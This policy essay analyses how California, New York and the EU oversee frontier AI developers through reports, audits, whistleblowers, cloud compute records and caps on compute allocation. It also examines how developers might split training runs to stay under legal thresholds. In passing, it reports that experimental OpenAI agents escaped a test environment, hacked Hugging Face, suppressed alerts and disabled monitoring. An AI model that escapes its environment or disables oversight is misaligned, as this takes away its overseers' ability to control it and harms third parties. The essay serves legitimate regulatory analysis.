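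SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, covers a developer from the moment a training run begins, but California requires no notice that the run has begun. A large frontier developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its weights and manages the risks of using its own models. The developer reviews the framework every year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

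Frontier developers must issue a transparency report by the day they release a new model. Smaller developers' reports can contain little more than contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. By default, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. They can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

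New York's law has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. As Kwon and Casper note, this gives New York a list of the companies it regulates, which California lacks.

| Duty | Recipient and timing | What the recipient learns | What the recipient cannot check from the report |
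|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Commission, within two weeks | That a model meets or will meet the threshold | The compute estimate |
| EU Model Report | EU regulators, when the model goes on the market | Test results and capabilities | How well the developer chose and ran the tests |
| California safety framework | The public; yearly review | The precautions the developer promises | Whether staff follow them |
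| California transparency report | The public, by the day of release | Intended uses; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | The data behind the summaries |
| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default | The developer's view of the risks from its own use | The test data, or whether the summary omits a model |
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | That something has gone seriously wrong | Whether the developer left out other incidents |
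| New York disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services, before development, then every two years | Which companies the law covers | Which systems they run internally |

### What the reports reveal about purpose and care

SB 53 requires developers to list a model's "intended uses" in a transparency report, which is the closest the law comes to requiring them to disclose their purpose. Developers publish the list at release, after training is over, and it covers what customers may do with the model. A laboratory that trained a model mainly to help design its successor could truthfully list "coding and research assistance", and it would not have to list anything if it never released the model.

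The frameworks provide more evidence of care. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a court can compare what the company did with what it promised, without deciding how much care is enough. But the company chooses what to promise, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer that promises only to test "as appropriate" has a defence for skipping a test that it would lack if it had promised to run that test before every release.

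Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The original could matter in a later investigation, but it doesn't help people who read the redacted version when it is published.

For incident reports, the difficulty is deciding which events count. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It then lists four types of "critical safety incident":

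- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last type requires no injury but excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm.

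In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower reporting threshold so that developers must report such hackings. An attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage falls outside the first three types of reportable incident. Whether it belongs in the fourth depends on how the agents behaved towards OpenAI's monitoring and how much that behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would judge both points first, using records the state does not have.

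### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can learn about a released model without the developer's help. Customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper argue that a model used only by its developer produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot independently find out that it exists, what it can do or how employees are using it.

Internal models may also be more dangerous than the public versions. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and development. They may also let an internal model read private code, change experimental software or launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can normally do.

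California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It might mean hours of use, the number of employees or how much the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper also describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily in February. By March it may be much more capable, although the company judged each daily change too small to disclose. The quarterly summary will eventually cover the model, but without the test results that would show how much it had changed.

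The EU rules have a similar gap. Detailed Model Reports are due when a model goes on the market, but for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the high-level framework. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal models that a company builds into working systems, but no regulator or court has settled which internal models it covers.

Stronger powers would solve only part of the problem. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights. But the department would first have to know which companies to ask, and it lacks that information for internal models. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal model unlawfully for years unless an employee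 reported it.

The claim that internal use gives no signal is slightly too strong. Large data centres draw power, and the Hugging Face attack exposed experimental models because those models reached a victim outside the company. But electricity use reveals little about what employees ask a model to do, and a break-in is a poor way to learn about a training programme.

### Cloud companies as a second source

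Developers often rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the companies that rent them out, called compute providers, as intermediaries between developers and the government. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records of their customers' usage, verify some of their customers' claims and cut off those who broke the rules. Airlines already verify customers' identities and keep records, as do banks under money-laundering rules.

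Providers already know how many chip-hours they bill each customer. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, like those in the earlier worked example, reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours, even at 100% utilisation, so a customer billed for 20 million cannot have reached it on that provider's chips alone. If a customer was billed for 100 million chip-hours, it could have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, and a regulator would have reason to ask why it had declared no frontier model. The customer might have a good answer, such as having trained several smaller models or spent half the hours on inference.

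Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference, and estimate the computation used, without reading customers' code. They acknowledge that without direct access to code and data, providers cannot currently check what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Billing records can therefore support or contradict a developer's compute estimate, but they show very little about why the developer trained the model or how carefully.

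"Know-your-customer" checks add the customer's identity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes checks that would cover a company's ultimate owners, its key personnel and the stated purpose of the work. The customer would again be describing its own purpose, this time to a salesperson. Ansari also notes that one provider's records don't cover what the customer does with another provider or on its own machines.

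The United States began to build such a system with Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, since an American laboratory could otherwise train a dangerous model without its cloud provider telling anyone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer reporting by cloud companies, but nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if customers tried to evade reporting. When Ansari published the paper in April 2026, the EU, the US and the UK still had no independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers reported.

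Even a restored reporting scheme would be weakened because some leading developers run their own data centres and others have close partnerships with their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to these companies as well, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its usage internal. That would close a legal loophole, but a company that is both developer and operator would still be reporting on itself.

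### Auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor can ask for documents that never appear in a public report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, compute allocation records and minutes of company decisions. With that access, an auditor might find the planning memo that explains why a run took place.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second involves more private information and a broader look at the organisation. Auditors can rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level, and the paper judges the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Unless methods improve quickly, the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will catch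 careless companies more reliably than deliberately deceptive ones. The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, which is a problem for a yearly audit.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them, although an audit may help a developer limit its legal liability. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally included third-party audits, and that SB 53 left them out. Two laws from September 2026 set rules for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors of compliance with state AI law must register from 2029, though an executive order has since brought some of the laws'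 deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the past 12 months.

Auditors paid by laboratories also have a reason to soften their criticism if they want their contracts renewed. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

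Whistleblowers are more likely to know what a project was for. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard for civil litigation, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

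SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it. An engineer who schedules training runs may know more about their purpose than the safety team does, yet fall outside the definition, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation. Kwon and Casper add that even protected insiders have to recognise a problem, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their careers.

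### What a false statement costs

A defender of these laws could acknowledge most of these gaps and still expect honest reports. A company that lies has to keep its employees quiet, mislead any auditor it hires and hope that no investigator obtains its emails. The regulator does not need to measure anything if the company believes that a lie will eventually come out and leave it worse off than telling the truth would have.

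The direct penalty for lying under SB 53 is fairly small. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. Amendments had reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer. It is about 0.7% of the $139 million cost of the earlier example run at $2 per chip-hour. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught in a single lie, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000.

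The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it does not face this penalty for failing to do so. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The ban also exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt. But to punish a false report, the state may have to argue about what the company believed and what it had reason to know, which is the kind of question that reporting was supposed to make easier for the court.

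### The first year of SB 53

When SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and gave developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell from official figures how many incidents developers have reported.

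*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, defends the law's basic approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then verify. The review says much depends on California's early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents. It concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation capacity, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services.

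ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text largely supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and the Attorney General can sue, but the law doesn't give either office a routine power to inspect developers or demand the data behind their summaries.

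The most prominent enforcement case so far began with the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month. On 16 November he sued, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

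California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some support to defenders of reporting. The company's public claims about safety have become part of the case against it, and the investigation produced information the public did not have. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

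The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), quoting the complaint via the news site CyberScoop, reports that the company's responses contained "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive, saying it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

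If the state's account is right, the company withheld information without necessarily lying. A ban on false statements does little to prevent this and may encourage companies to say less, since a short summary contains fewer claims that could be false. A subpoena can demand more, but Bonta's came more than two months after the attack and concerned a company that had already announced the breach.

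The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, though a court may count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the penalties. So lying or withholding information may be riskier than SB 53's penalty alone would make it, but there is little evidence from the first year that the risk deters companies whose conduct has not already caused a public incident.

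On 18 November, two days after the suit, Newsom released recommendations from an expert panel. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that the panel would cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, protect contractors and former employees who report problems, and consider having the state assign auditors. The shorter deadline would give the state the developer's account sooner, and the auditor and whistleblower changes could give the state accounts that the developer does not control.

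## Keeping a training run below the threshold

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk normally apply to a developer whose training run reaches 10^25 operations. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 normally avoids them, even though its model would be almost as capable as one trained with 10.1 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, calculate from published experiments that a developer needs about 14.4% more compute to cut a model's test loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) by 2%. A company that had planned a run of 1.14 × 10^25 operations could therefore stay under the EU threshold and lose very little performance. Any fixed threshold has this effect when the duties start all at once but what lawmakers care about changes gradually.

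A developer may lawfully keep a training run below the threshold, even if it does so only to avoid paperwork. It may also lawfully get the performance of a larger run from a smaller one, which efficiency gains allow more developers to do every year. But a developer can also exceed the threshold and arrange the work so that nobody else sees the total. If it uses 1.6 × 10^25 operations and reports only 8 × 10^24, that report is false.

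### Splitting a run among providers and sites

Compute structuring means dividing a training run into parts so that no part reaches a threshold. Ansari compares it to breaking up bank payments to stay below a reporting limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) distinguish runs split in time from runs split in space. A run split in time is a chain of jobs, each of which continues training the model from where the previous job stopped. This costs little extra because the developer only changes how it books the chips. In a run split in space, several groups of chips train copies of the model on different data at the same time and regularly combine the results.

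Combining the copies used to require very fast connections, which kept large runs inside one building. Newer methods combine them much less often, cutting communication by up to a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The paper uses "distributed" for a run that one company coordinates over several distant sites, and "decentralised" for one in which many contributors pool their chips with nobody in charge.

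Large companies have a good reason to distribute their training across data centres. The biggest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, enough for about 80,000 households, and few places can supply that much power to a single customer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Meta used one or two for its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, as Scher and Thiergart note. A company might also move a half-finished run to a new provider because its contract expired. A verifier can therefore infer almost nothing about a company's intent from the fact that it split a run across sites or providers.

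Decentralised training also makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that when several parties develop a model together, the EU usually treats the coordinator, or sometimes the consortium, as its provider. A network without a coordinator would leave the regulator with hundreds of contributors, each of whom had supplied a small part of the compute. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no project fully worked this way, but several start-ups were aiming to. The start-ups' motive was political and unrelated to thresholds, as they wanted to break the largest companies' hold on AI.

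### What it would cost to hide a run

Moving a run to several large data centres hides it from a single cloud provider but not from a satellite. To escape physical detection as well, a developer would need many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models such an operation, with sites that communicate over ordinary broadband. It limits each site to 16 H100-equivalents, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require registration. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty.

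| Total compute | Rule it would evade | Hardware cost | Compute that would give an equally good model at one efficient site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first run slightly overshoots its target. Each threshold is ten times the one before, but the cost rises about 19-fold and then about 120-fold, because the sites become less efficient as their number grows. For $3.8 billion, the evader would get a model only about as good as one an efficient single-site run could produce with a fifth of the compute.

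The cost estimates are probably too low for a developer in a hurry. Rahman allows up to 740 days for a run, assuming that a treaty has slowed progress in chips, software and investment. At the current pace, a later run on better equipment would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months. An evader who wanted to finish in six months would need at least four times as much hardware.

There is also little experience with large runs of this kind. The largest published one, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and the estimates for the biggest networks are extrapolated from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. A run at the treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations would be only about twice the size of Covenant-72B, so the estimate for that threshold deserves more confidence than the one for California's.

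Rahman concludes that evasion is technically possible at every threshold but "economically unpalatable" for now. Evasion at 10^25 costs about three times as much as training at a single site. A company is unlikely to pay that just to avoid the notices, tests and reports that existing laws require, especially since it would then have to explain where its new model came from. A ban gives developers a stronger motive to evade, because they have no lawful way to train the model at all. The motive is therefore strongest under the draft treaty, where evasion also costs the least.

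### Building on an existing model

A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Fine-tuning is common, and by the end of 2024 the Hugging Face site listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

Other kinds of reuse save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can produce a comparable model with up to ten times less compute. In reinforcement learning, a new model that learns from an already trained one can match it with 10 to 15 times less compute, or surpass it with two to five times less. Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Most of these figures are rough because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

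Companies use all these methods to save money. A business that distils a large model into a small one usually wants a product that is cheap to run, and the lower FLOP count is a side effect. Its engineers would make the same choice if the law had no threshold.

### Moving effort from training to inference

A developer can train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can reduce training compute by about 99%. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per request can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

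If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the same model would cost between $1 and $10 per answer at the lower of those exchange rates, which is too much for a popular chatbot. Long computations at inference are now common because of reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of a wish to avoid regulation.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. The rule would be hard to apply, because users often decide how long a model works on their request. A model could cross the threshold months after release because a customer had set it to work longer.

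### Adding up related runs

The obvious way to counter structuring is to add up the operations used by all the parts of a run. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers set limits on a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job that exceeds all three limits would count as training, and one that exceeds only some would count as potential training. The limit on total operations would be far below the legal threshold, at perhaps 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26. The providers would then add up the operations in a customer's suspect jobs if the jobs ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. A total above the legal threshold would lead to an inspection.

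The low first limit makes it much harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a run among providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. If a developer divided 10^26 operations evenly among ten, each would still handle 10^25, ten times the level at which it starts counting. Heim and colleagues also thought that even finding more than ten providers with enough capacity would be very hard.

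But the providers have to share what they see, using identifiers that show when two customers are the same company. Seferis and Fist consider this technically easy but politically hard, because it needs cooperation between the United States, the EU and China. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the method also depends on each provider recognising when a customer is training a model. The method does not cover developers that own their chips.

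Its authors say it would fail in one case, when parallel training exchanges almost no data. They thought this unlikely for frontier models, partly because the experiments they knew of used only four servers. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument, because its developers compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality.

Even with perfect information, somebody must decide which jobs belong together. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 and a regulator examines four developers:

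- Laboratory A trains one model in four stages of 4 × 10^24, each with a different provider.
- Company B trains four unrelated models, each with 4 × 10^24.
- Company C takes a public model trained with 9 × 10^24 and spends 1.2 × 10^24 adapting it to medical records.
- Laboratory D takes the same public model and spends 1.2 × 10^24 on reasoning training, which makes it much more capable.

| What the regulator counts | A | B | C | D |
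|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each job separately | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| All of a customer's jobs | Over (1.6 × 10^25) | Over (1.6 × 10^25) | Under | Under |
| Everything that went into one model | Over (1.6 × 10^25) | Under | Over (1.02 × 10^25) | Over (1.02 × 10^25) |
| The same, ignoring fine-tuning of up to 15% | Over (1.6 × 10^25) | Under | Under | Under |

Adding up each customer's jobs flags A, but it also flags B, which has never trained a model above 4 × 10^24. B's records could show that this is a false alarm. Counting all the compute that went into one model avoids flagging B, but the regulator then needs to know which jobs passed weights to one another, and billing records do not show that. This second rule also flags C, whose medical model does exceed the threshold. The rule is over-inclusive in this case because C has done nothing that the lawmaker was worried about.

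The last row uses a proposal from Pistillo and Villalobos to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They rounded up from 14.4%, the amount that produces a measurable improvement. Training a frontier model costs around $100 million, so fine-tuning it beyond the 15% mark would cost over $15 million, and the rule would spare individuals, universities and small companies.

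It would exempt Laboratory D as well. The 15% figure assumes that extra compute improves a model about as much as more pre-training would, but reasoning training improves it far more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that the compute OpenAI used for o1's reasoning training would have achieved almost nothing if used to pre-train GPT-4o further. C and D have the same totals and percentages, so no rule based on either number can distinguish them.

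The EU's one-third rule for companies that modify other developers' models is even more lenient. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rule will not affect most fine-tuning. If a company does not know and cannot estimate the original compute, its threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

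For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. The tenfold reduction matches the largest savings, so it would be too strict for many students. In one comparison they cite, distillation saved 60% of the compute. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would then be as good as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, but the lowered threshold of 10^24 would still cover it.

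### Registering chips and limiting memory

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Because the authorities follow each chip from the factory, a registry works about as well for small sites as for large ones, unlike a search for suspicious buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

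Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it has located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Even a small share of these would matter, since the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needed only 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. New chips could report their location, but manufacturers cannot add this feature to many older ones.

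A registry also has to define which clusters are large enough to register. Existing proposals base this only on speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site train a larger model. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more. Most research groups would be unaffected, because a standard server with eight chips has 640 gigabytes.

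*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if a memory limit proves insufficient, governments could lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, though this would bring more ordinary users under supervision. The paper also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but Rahman rates this as very weak because most traffic is encrypted and distributed training uses too little bandwidth to stand out.

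Mueller, the most sceptical critic, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The argument is most persuasive for low thresholds. Kryś and colleagues observe that the new training methods change where the chips can be but do not reduce the number needed, and that a frontier model still needs a great many specialised chips.

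### Inspections and whistleblowers

Splitting a run among many sites creates more places for an inspector to find and more people who know about it. A short-notice inspection of one site can produce evidence about the rest. But some newer training methods keep working when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

Rahman also recommends paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. An operation with hundreds of sites needs staff to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman expects such programmes to work well against private groups and poorly against governments, because it is difficult for a foreign authority to reach or protect government employees. The programmes would also be less useful at the treaty's threshold, where $1.6 million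 of hardware fits into a couple of small sites that a handful of people could run.

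## Classifying compute by what it is used for

Enforcing a cap on research that makes AI more capable requires sorting a company's compute by purpose. The most detailed scheme is the verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD, which Lifland outlined on 10 November 2026 and Dean and Larsen developed a week later. A company would regularly publish the share of its compute that goes to each kind of work, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

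Lifland wants the scheme to cover research as well as large training runs. A company that could not start a large run could still improve its algorithms through small experiments, then apply all the improvements at once when training resumed. Lifland also argues that auditors need to account for every chip, even when the rule concerns something else, such as a required safeguard, because companies could break almost any limit on AI development by using unmonitored chips.

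This proposal is untested. Dean and Larsen published it quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are "not very confident in any given detail".

### Logging the work

Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips and the GPU-hours it used. For a research job, the log would list the owner, the code and datasets, and any further jobs it started. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) launched the job, the log would identify that agent, so an auditor could trace the experiment back to a person. For customer use, the log would list the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for internal use of a model would be similar, but would also list any research jobs the model launched.

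The company would also keep transcripts, except for customers it has promised "zero data retention", meaning it will not store their text. For those customers, an auditor would see the account and the number of tokens but not what the model did.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with invented entries. One research job of 96,000 GPU-hours runs train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9 and is almost certainly training a model. Another, of 12,400 GPU-hours, runs evals.py with rl-envs-v2. The names suggest evaluations and reinforcement-learning environments, so the job could be a safety test or a step in training a stronger model. To find out which, an auditor would have to read the code or ask the job's owner.

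The company then converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and the conversion ratio affects the result. Suppose 80,000 H100s serve customers while 4,000 newer chips are used for all the capabilities research. If each new chip does the work of five H100s, that research takes 20% of the compute. If the company counts each one as four, the reported share falls to 16.7%. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their ratios so that outsiders could challenge them.

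AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs. Finally, the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

### What a 20% cap would require

Dean and Larsen give an example of a disclosure without any limit and another with capabilities work held to 20%.

| Use of compute | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
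| Customer use that feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They describe customer use that feeds training as part of serving customers, but the first column adds up to 100% only if the 2% for this use is counted separately. They count it toward capabilities because it improves later models, so capabilities take 66% of the compute before the cap. Internal inference has no row of its own and presumably falls under the two kinds of R&D.

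For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the cap would reduce capabilities work from 66,000 chips to 20,000. The company would have to find other work for 46,000 chips, 70% of those it had used to improve its models. In the example, 32,000 of them go to serving customers, 7,000 to misuse classifiers, and 7,000 to non-capabilities research. Unless customers wanted well over twice as much service as before, the company would have to leave chips idle or find more safety research to do.

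The cap slows training but doesn't stop it. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier worked example, 66,000 chips perform 10^26 operations in about 44 days, and 20,000 chips take about 145. Progress would probably slow by less than those figures suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so laboratories that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than expected. The article presents this as reassuring for the American lead over China, but this effect also makes the cap less effective.

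Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

A company could also loosen the cap by buying chips, because the limit is a share of its total. If its fleet grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new fleet would equal 66% of the old one. The new chips might not have to run, because the example counts idle chips in the total. A company that used 20,000 of its 80,000 chips for capabilities work would be at 25%, but could get down to 20% by installing another 20,000 and leaving them switched off. An absolute limit, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists among the possible designs, would close this loophole.

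### Which work raises capabilities

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, work counts as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, but they use looser wording elsewhere. Non-capabilities R&D may have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and internal inference counts as safety work if it has no "significant" ones. An experiment that made a model very slightly better at programming would be capabilities work under the first test but perhaps not under the other two. They say the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt compute to make large capability gains, which suggests that they would tolerate small ones.

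The rule is supposed to classify compute by its effect instead of its purpose, but one of its examples, "experiments to improve algorithms and data", still depends on purpose. Such an experiment may fail, and it still counts because of what the researchers were trying to do. If a company reports every two weeks, many experiments will be unfinished at the time of each report, and the researchers' aims will probably be the best evidence reviewers have.

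Safety research that also improves the model is the hardest to classify. Suppose a team trains a model to admit when it is unsure. The model misleads fewer users, but the company's engineers also waste less time on wrong answers and build the next model faster. Under the strict rule this is capabilities work, so the project would compete with ordinary model development for the same 20%. Under the looser wording, the company could label it safety research and run it outside the cap. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. If so, little research would count as non-capabilities work under the strict rule.

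Evaluations raise a similar problem. A safety team can use a set of hacking tasks to test whether a model is dangerous, and a research team can use the same tasks to test which of two training methods worked better. The EU leaves evaluations out of its count of training compute, but a pacing rule that did the same would exempt much of the testing that guides model development.

Reinforcement-learning rollouts, the attempts a model makes during training, are easier to classify because they directly change its weights. However, Dean and Larsen count them as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents, so an auditor would still have to separate them from those other uses.

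A company could also pay an outside firm to generate rollouts or synthetic data with the company's own model, then buy the results. The log would record this as customer use. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Dean and Larsen list using outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because a company can do it without explicit deception. They want each report to state that the company is not using outside compute.

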